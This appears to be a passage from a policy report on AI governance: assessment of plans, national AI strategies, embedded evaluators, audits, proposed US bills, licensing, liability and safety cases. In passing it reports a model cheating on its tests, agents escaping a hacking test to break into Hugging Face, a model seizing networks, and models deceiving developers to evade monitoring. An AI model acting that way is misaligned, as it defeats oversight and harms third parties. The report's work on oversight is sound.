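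### How environmental law assesses plans

Environmental regulators faced the same problem with roads and power stations. By the time officials assess a single motorway, the government may already have decided to move most freight by road, so they can do little more than suggest a different route. The European Union's *Directive 2001/42/EC* (2001) therefore also requires authorities to assess certain plans and programmes, including those for transport, energy, waste and land use that set the framework for approving later projects.

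Before it adopts such a plan, the authority has to:

1. describe the current state of the environment and how it would probably change without the plan
2. evaluate the plan's significant effects, including cumulative ones, and compare reasonable alternatives
3. consult environmental authorities, the public and any neighbouring country that the plan may seriously affect
4. take the report and the responses into account

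Afterwards it must publish why it chose the plan over the alternatives, and monitor the plan's effects so it can correct unforeseen harm early. Like the American environmental statute, the directive does not forbid harmful plans.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the Directive 2001/42/EC* (2019) found that these assessments had influenced the final content of plans, including the location and design of projects. But people involved in the process said that political, social or economic interests often limited this influence. They also thought the benefits outweighed the costs, although the Commission had no usable figures on costs across the EU. *REFIT of the SEA Directive* (2020), an academic article on the evaluation, lists difficulties that all member states shared, including unclear scope, bad timing and weak public engagement. So there is reasonable evidence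 that assessing a plan can change it, but not that it will when powerful interests favour the plan.

Christofi proposes a similar procedure for cities that adopt a smart city strategy. The city would keep a register of projects, as Amsterdam has begun to do by requiring organisations to report sensors in public spaces. It would publish the projects' impact assessments, ask residents how the technology affects them, and consult data protection and equality bodies. One authority, probably the municipality, would lead the procedure.

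For lending, the finance ministry could first find out which models the banks use. It could then compare options such as letting every bank rent the same model, requiring the largest banks to use different ones, or guaranteeing that a loan officer rereads every refusal. Afterwards, the banking supervisor would track the share of good applicants whom every bank refuses, which no bank can calculate from its own files.

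AI is harder to assess this way than pollution because some of its effects, such as those on how freely people move around a city, have no agreed measure. Christofi suggests that where data is lacking, assessors could work through scenarios instead of trying to predict one outcome.

Copying the directive word for word would also miss many AI strategies. The directive covers only plans that laws or administrative rules require, but governments often adopt AI strategies by choice. It also exempts plans that serve only national defence, as well as all budgets, and governments often carry out AI strategies by spending money.

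### What the strategies contain

Most AI strategies are mainly plans to use more AI. The table compares the American plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), with the British plan as described a year later in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). It also includes two EU documents, China's "AI Plus" policy, and the strategies that large US agencies had to publish.

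| Strategy | Adoption and competitiveness | Risk reduction | Who is responsible | What the government measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Fewer rules, faster adoption, data centres, exports | Model evaluations; research on understanding and controlling models | A named lead agency for many actions | Adoption, jobs, wages, productivity |
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Computing power, skills, AI in public services | AI Security Institute; support for independent checks on AI | Mainly the science and technology department | Actions met, investment pledged, computing capacity, courses delivered |
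| EU AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025, and Apply AI Strategy, October 2025 | At least triple data centre capacity in five to seven years; more AI in industry and government | Left mainly to the AI Act | European Commission, with member states | Capacity and adoption; a planned observatory would track effects by sector |
| China's AI Plus policy, August 2025 | Wide use of AI in science, industry, consumption and government | Safety rules; assessment of risks to employment | National planning commission coordinates; ministries and provinces carry out | Adoption of smart devices and agents: over 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
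| US agency strategies, September 2025 | Removing barriers to AI use | Plans to manage risks, including to security and privacy | Each agency | The agency's own progress in using AI |

The White House's plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a general-purpose model produced a particular output. It assigns the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency a research programme on this problem and on AI control, which is the part most relevant to agents. But the plan also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework. Misinformation is an example of a harm that spreads across society in small amounts, and organisations that follow the framework will have one less reason to look for it.

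Britain's main commitment on general-purpose models is to fund their testing. The EU relies on the duties in the AI Act. China's policy sets a target for the spread of agents, which makes it more urgent to find out how agents with different owners interact.

The American agency strategies come from the same memorandum that requires impact assessments for high-impact AI. Vought gave the 24 or so largest agencies 180 days to publish a strategy. Each strategy must list the agency's most important current and planned uses, assess how advanced its use of AI is, and cover seven kinds of preparation. Managing risk is one of the seven, alongside others such as infrastructure, data and staff.

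Some agencies say in their strategies who will enforce the memorandum's safeguards. According to National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025), the Department of Veterans Affairs lets its Chief AI Officer suspend or end any use that lacks them. But this control applies to one use at a time, and the memorandum does not require the department to consider its 90 high-impact uses together, although several could affect the same patient.

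### How much governments have carried out

The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, checked all 103 recommendations in the American plan against public evidence up to 27 August 2026. The administration had completed a public administrative output for seven, partly implemented 54 and was still working on nine. The Center could not verify the status of the other 33 from public evidence. Agencies had done better on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document than on those that depended on construction, money from Congress or agreement with others.

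The recommendations on risk follow the same pattern. The government's testing centre published evaluations of several Chinese models, but the record does not yet show how agencies use the findings. The audit found no new government-wide enforcement of screening for synthetic DNA orders, and no new way for suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers. Some of this work may be secret, so the audit can't rule out that someone is doing it.

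The UK government counts 38 of its 50 actions (76%) as met. This figure is not comparable with the seven completed American recommendations, because the UK government assessed its own work and the two counts use different standards. The UK government also reports that Britain's AI computing capacity has grown from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs (a measure of calculations per second). Reaching the target of 420 by 2030 would require growth of about 82% a year for five years.

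Progress on regulation was slower. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that the government had met only half of the plan's recommendations on regulation, and the news service MLex reported that this area had made the least progress.

Even a completed action may provide little information about risk. Hospitals now use AI on a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. That figure shows how widely AI is used, but not whether patients are safer. To find that out, the government would have to count missed cancers and false alarms, and check whether hospitals using the same software make the same mistakes.

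### What a plan without legal force can do

A fair objection to AI strategies is that they bind nobody. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* explains that the American plan has no legal force of its own. It works through later orders, agency rules and spending. A clerk who loses a job cannot sue the government for neglecting its strategy.

But strategies help decide who gets money and staff. Britain gave its AI Security Institute £240 million in 2025, and the institute has more than 100 technical staff. The EU's model evaluation unit, which has much stronger powers, started enforcement with 36 people. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* reports that a US platform where agencies can test and use generative AI opened in August 2025, a month after the plan.

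Strategies can also weaken or delay rules. The American plan recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. In December 2025 an executive order set up a process for identifying such laws and linked it to federal grants. In January the Justice Department created a task force to challenge them in court. Colorado repealed its impact assessment duty four months later, partly under pressure from the administration. The risk of losing grants or being sued gave states good reason to take the plan seriously, though it was probably only one cause of the repeal.

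This answers the objection that strategies have no effect, but it does not show that governments use them to examine cumulative effects. They come closest on employment. The American plan calls for a research hub that would study AI's effects on workers and plan for different scenarios, Britain has created a unit on the future of work, and China's policy calls for assessing risks to jobs. These measures could warn a government that its adoption targets are displacing people faster than they can retrain, but they would not detect a feedback loop between a bank's AI agent and a letting company's.

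Britain's plan for AI tutoring would be a good place to try a wider assessment. The government wants tools that could support up to 450,000 children from poorer families. A school can test whether a tutor explains fractions well, but only the government can compare the effects of basing all those children's tutors on one model, using several models, or spending the same money on human tutors. It should make that comparison before it signs long contracts that would make the plan more expensive to change.

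## What changes have been proposed, and what speaks against them?

A government that compares AI tutors before signing a contract still depends on what the developers tell it, as do the AI Office when it reads a model report and a bank that rents a model. Most of the changes that companies, campaigners and legislators proposed in 2026 would have someone else check the developer's work. The proposals differ on who should check it and whether the developer should have to wait for the result.

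### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit that caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests, nearly the same access as its own staff. They have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such assessors to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see this material and publish their conclusions.

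METR published its first results on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the company's own account of the risks from automating AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data, and an outsider with only the public version would have had trouble reaching the second judgement.

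Readers cannot check the judgement, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR may disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic wanted to withhold anything that could speed up other developers, which is a respectable reason. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts, who cannot see it, might have interpreted it differently.

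OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

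The most serious of these problems is that Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. A law could fix that, and Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called in September for Congress to require independent monitors at all AI companies. It would be harder to find enough people who understand these models and have no personal ties to the companies that build them. Redaction has a simpler remedy: give the full report to a regulator that can keep it confidential. The EU's Code of Practice comes close to this because it requires a developer's model report to include any available reports from outside evaluators.

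### Auditors and official checks

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promises outside checks. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. A government task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and agreed the first deadlines with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

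Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the accord has no penalties for missed deadlines. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies hire their auditors in December, before the January control standards settle what the auditors should check.

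Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe what such a check could involve. They distinguish an audit, which usually looks at a system's results after deployment, from assurance, which also examines how an organisation built the system and continues throughout its life. Their method consists of assigning responsibilities to everyone involved, interviewing them, grading the work against a list of good practices and recommending improvements. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The early results were good, and they found problems specific to each system. But each tool had a single use, so the trial gives little evidence on whether the method would work for a general-purpose model.

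Who reads an audit matters as much as how it is done. In New York City, some employers paid for a bias audit and then chose not to post it. If the Accord's auditors report only to the companies that hire them, a company could likewise withhold an unwelcome finding.

In the open letter that Uuk describes, European campaigners point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The Commission already has the legal power to do this, but not enough staff.

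Officials could rerun a random sample of tests instead of all of them. Suppose a developer reports 40 results, three of them false, and the AI Office reruns the tests behind a random fifth of them. The chance that the sample includes at least one false result is about 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If ten are false, the chance is about 90%. Rerunning tests can expose dishonest or careless reporting, but a badly designed test will give the same misleading score.

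### Three bills in Congress

An assessor who finds a serious danger can only publish it or tell the company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American bills that would let the government act on such a finding. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

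| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule before release | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve the model | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
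| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House |
| Status in early December 2026 | July version in committee; Trahan has since revised it | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the original to two committees on 23 July. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with Trahan, has not joined the revised version. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs in the next Congress, and Uuk notes that Democrats will control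 both chambers.

Private verifiers would work under government licences, which the government could revoke if their work proved inadequate. Fathom, which promotes this model, likes that the July bill sets one public standard (adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk) and lets competing verifiers improve their methods of checking compliance. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry group NetChoice objected to an earlier draft because audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets.

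A bigger worry is that verifiers compete for very few clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a different blueprint, counts roughly five leading developers and suggests that with so few, the government could do the assessments faster and more independently. If five developers can choose among several verifiers, a strict verifier may lose a client that makes up a fifth of the market. A regulator could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning verifiers to developers.

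The SAFE AI Act would avoid the problem by having government staff test models both before a company uses them internally and before release. Testing before internal use would close much of the gap that the summer's incidents exposed, since OpenAI never meant to sell the main model involved. But it might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability, and government evaluators would need to run similar tests.

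The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months, a delay Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fifteenfold in that time. The bill will therefore need to adapt as the technology changes, and Rep. Sara Jacobs' office describes it as built to do so (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

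Any approval scheme also depends on the regulator's capacity, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes. If developers submit four models a month and officials can examine two, 24 models are waiting after a year. The regulator then has to delay useful products or approve models it has barely examined. Political pressure would probably favour approval, and customers may trust an approved model more than an unchecked one, even if the regulator has barely examined it.

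### Approval without a law

The United States already had something close to an approval scheme in 2026. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release but describes this as voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published an argument that the order creates what a compulsory scheme would need, in particular a government benchmark for dangerous hacking ability, and that the administration should make the review binding.

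In practice the government has used other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it apparently followed a report from Amazon of a way around a model's safeguards, without formal testing or an agreed threshold. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of government-vetted users, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

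In October, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress agrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which reports that the administration completed its framework in early August without publishing it. That month, five Democratic senators asked what standards the government used to judge a model (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information in early November.

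These events show that a government can stop a model within days, which the EU has yet to do. They are also the best argument for writing that power into statute. A developer cannot design a model to meet a secret standard, and the public cannot tell whether officials acted for safety or, as Transformer suspected they might have, to punish a company they disliked. According to a second Just Security article, courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme that had no legal basis.

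Another objection, from Stratfor, is that limits on American models slow innovation and help Chinese competitors sell theirs. This is a real drawback if reviews are long or unpredictable. A fixed 30-day review would do less damage because developers and customers could plan for it, which they could not do for Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal. But no American approval scheme can stop people in other countries from releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download.

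### Regulating the company

A regulator could supervise the whole company that develops the most advanced AI, instead of asking whether a model or use is risky. The July version of the FRONTIER Act moved toward this by basing its coverage on a company's spending on AI research and development. Rep. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that this would cover only a handful of companies. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, instead required revenue of more than $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That is a tenth of the revenue threshold in California's SB 53.

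This approach would reach developers whose efficient models stay below the compute thresholds, and it could also reveal weaknesses that duties on each model might miss. One of OpenAI's failures before the Hugging Face break-in was that the people handling a problem in July didn't understand a related warning from May. An assessment of a single model wouldn't necessarily find that weakness, but a supervisor who examined how the company handles warnings might. The approach would also apply whether or not the company planned to sell the model.

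Bank supervision works partly this way, and Britain's rules for senior managers in finance add personal responsibility. But a company can have a competent board, good security and clear reporting lines and still release a model that helps a gang attack hospitals, so a supervisor of companies would still need tests of individual models. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have the same limit.

The approach also misses small companies with cheap distilled models. A lower spending threshold would catch more of them, but also many firms whose models are harmless. Most harmful uses happen at organisations that develop no AI, such as the town council with its chatbot, and the approach doesn't help these organisations whatever the spending threshold.

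### Assessment that continues during use

Continuous assessment would keep the assessment of the bank's loan agent up to date by requiring a new review after certain events instead of on fixed dates. The bank might agree to reopen its assessment if the gap between districts exceeds three percentage points, the supplier replaces the model, the agent gets access to a new kind of record, or the bank learns of a serious incident at another of the supplier's customers.

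The GDPR and the Code of Practice already contain part of this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that supervision after the event no longer manages risk when an agent makes and carries out decisions itself, and that regulators should become active instead of reactive. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes something like a driving test for self-driving vehicles, but a vehicle does one job, so such a test suits the bank's agent less well.

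More monitoring also produces more false alarms. If the bank tracks 20 independent measures a month, and chance alone pushes each over its limit 5% of the time, it gets one false alarm a month on average. The chance of a month with none is about 36% (0.95^20). The analyst will either spend much of the month on false alarms or start to ignore them. Looser limits would reduce false alarms but let the agent drift further before anyone notices.

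Some harms also take a long time to show up. The bank may wait a year or more to find out which borrowers default. To investigate a change, it also needs detailed logs, which contain applicants' payslips and messages. Continuous assessment can therefore create a privacy risk that a single assessment before use would not.

Incident reports take less work, because one organisation's failure can prompt others to check their own systems, as OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to do. Legislators have to decide whether a failure counts as an incident before it causes harm. The Great American AI Act draft did not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so it could have covered some failures that state laws leave out. But unlike the state laws, it did not include cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The most useful definition would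 include both failures that have not caused harm and this kind of deception, since either can be an early sign of something worse.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer has to argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. Missing knowledge weakens that argument, whereas in Canada's questionnaire it can lower the risk score.

The developer of the programming model that took over 8 of 40 networks could hardly argue that the model is unable to attack a hospital. It might argue that criminals cannot get the model to help them for long, that monitoring will catch those who get help, and that the developer can then cut them off in time. It would need separate evidence for each claim, such as tests by skilled attackers and records of how quickly it closed earlier accounts.

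Setting out the argument makes its weak points easier to see. Suppose the argument depends on ten independent claims, all of which must be true, and the developer is 97% sure of each. The chance that all ten are true is then 0.97^10, or about 74%. A reader who approved the claims one at a time might not notice the 26% chance that at least one is false.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power, which AIGS Canada cites as examples to follow, can list the ways a system may fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model. Jackson and colleagues describe one way to adapt the older methods. Assessors work forward from a system's abilities to possible harms and backward from harms to the abilities that would cause them, then estimate each risk as a range and record their assumptions. This makes the search more thorough, but assessors can still miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

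The developer also chooses the argument and has a strong interest in winning it. A good team of writers could probably make a plausible case for releasing a model that should be withheld. A regulator could respond by paying a second team, with full access, to write the case against release. METR did something similar on a small scale in its review of Anthropic's risk report, accepting the main conclusion but questioning whether the models had crossed a threshold.

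The Code of Practice already requires a developer to explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable, so a compulsory safety case would not be entirely new in Europe. Making the developer wait until an official accepted the argument would be a larger change. For ordinary uses, only someone who knows the system well could realistically write a safety case. That would include the company that sells the loan model but not a town council that subscribes to a chatbot.

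### Relying on liability, notice and appeal

The remaining proposal is to require less in advance and rely on courts, notices and appeals, as Colorado's replacement law mostly does. The dentist in Dean Ball's story would then not have to describe a use of AI before trying it. More of the effort would also go to cases where harm occurs, whereas an assessment takes the same work whether or not anyone gets hurt.

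Liability works badly if courts require the harm to have been foreseeable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine depends on what people could foresee and what precautions they took. It also cites Selbst's argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. A bank could then escape liability for its AI agent because nobody understands the agent, which would reward ignorance much as Canada's questionnaire does.

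Legislators could hold organisations responsible regardless of what they foresaw. A United Nations model law on automated contracting makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. If the bank's agent offered a loan at 8% instead of 9%, the bank would probably have to honour the offer, but perhaps not if the agent offered 0.1%. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Depending on how the final text treats fault, a victim in Hugging Face's position might then recover its losses without proving that the developer should have expected the break-in.

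Liability rules of this kind have been politically difficult. After the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, state legislators shifted from liability to transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to a regime's other duties, but that turning the principle into a workable standard is the hardest part.

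Even under a clear standard, a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer with $50 million in assets causes $1 billion in damage, its victims recover at most 5% of their losses, and the developer has less reason to prevent damage it could not pay for. Compulsory insurance would help, but the insurer would want to know how risky the model is before setting a price, so it would probably ask for an assessment.

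Small or hidden harms, such as the council chatbot's wrong answer about benefits, rarely reach a court. A rejected applicant who wants to prove discrimination may need the figures in an assessment, so replacing assessments with liability could weaken liability too.

### Which shortcomings the proposals address

| Shortcoming | Proposal | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Developers judge their own models | Assessors, auditors and official checks | Developers can redact findings, and can end voluntary access |
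| Millions of people may use a model before an official reads its report | Government approval before release | Too few staff, secret or arbitrary criteria, and models released abroad |
| Compute thresholds miss efficient models, and some rules miss internal use | Regulating the company | Small firms with dangerous models |
| Assessments go out of date | Reviews during use and incident reports | False alarms, late data and more stored personal information |
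| Missing knowledge can lower the risk score | Safety cases | Dangers that nobody thought of, and one-sided arguments |
| A refused applicant gains little from an assessment | Liability, notice and appeal | Patterns that no single applicant can see, and companies that can't pay |
| Nobody in a supply chain sees the whole system | Partly liability | The victim may not be able to find out whose part caused the harm |
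| A use with a low-risk label can still do harm | None in advance; liability may help afterwards | A letter with the wrong appeal deadline still needs no assessment |
| Tests cannot show everything a model can or will do | None | Outside testers and regulators face the same limits |
| Small effects of many systems add up | None of these; assessments of whole plans come closest | No single company or user can measure the total |
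| Nobody knows whether assessments reduce harm | None | Researchers still need comparable data from before and after a rule takes effect |
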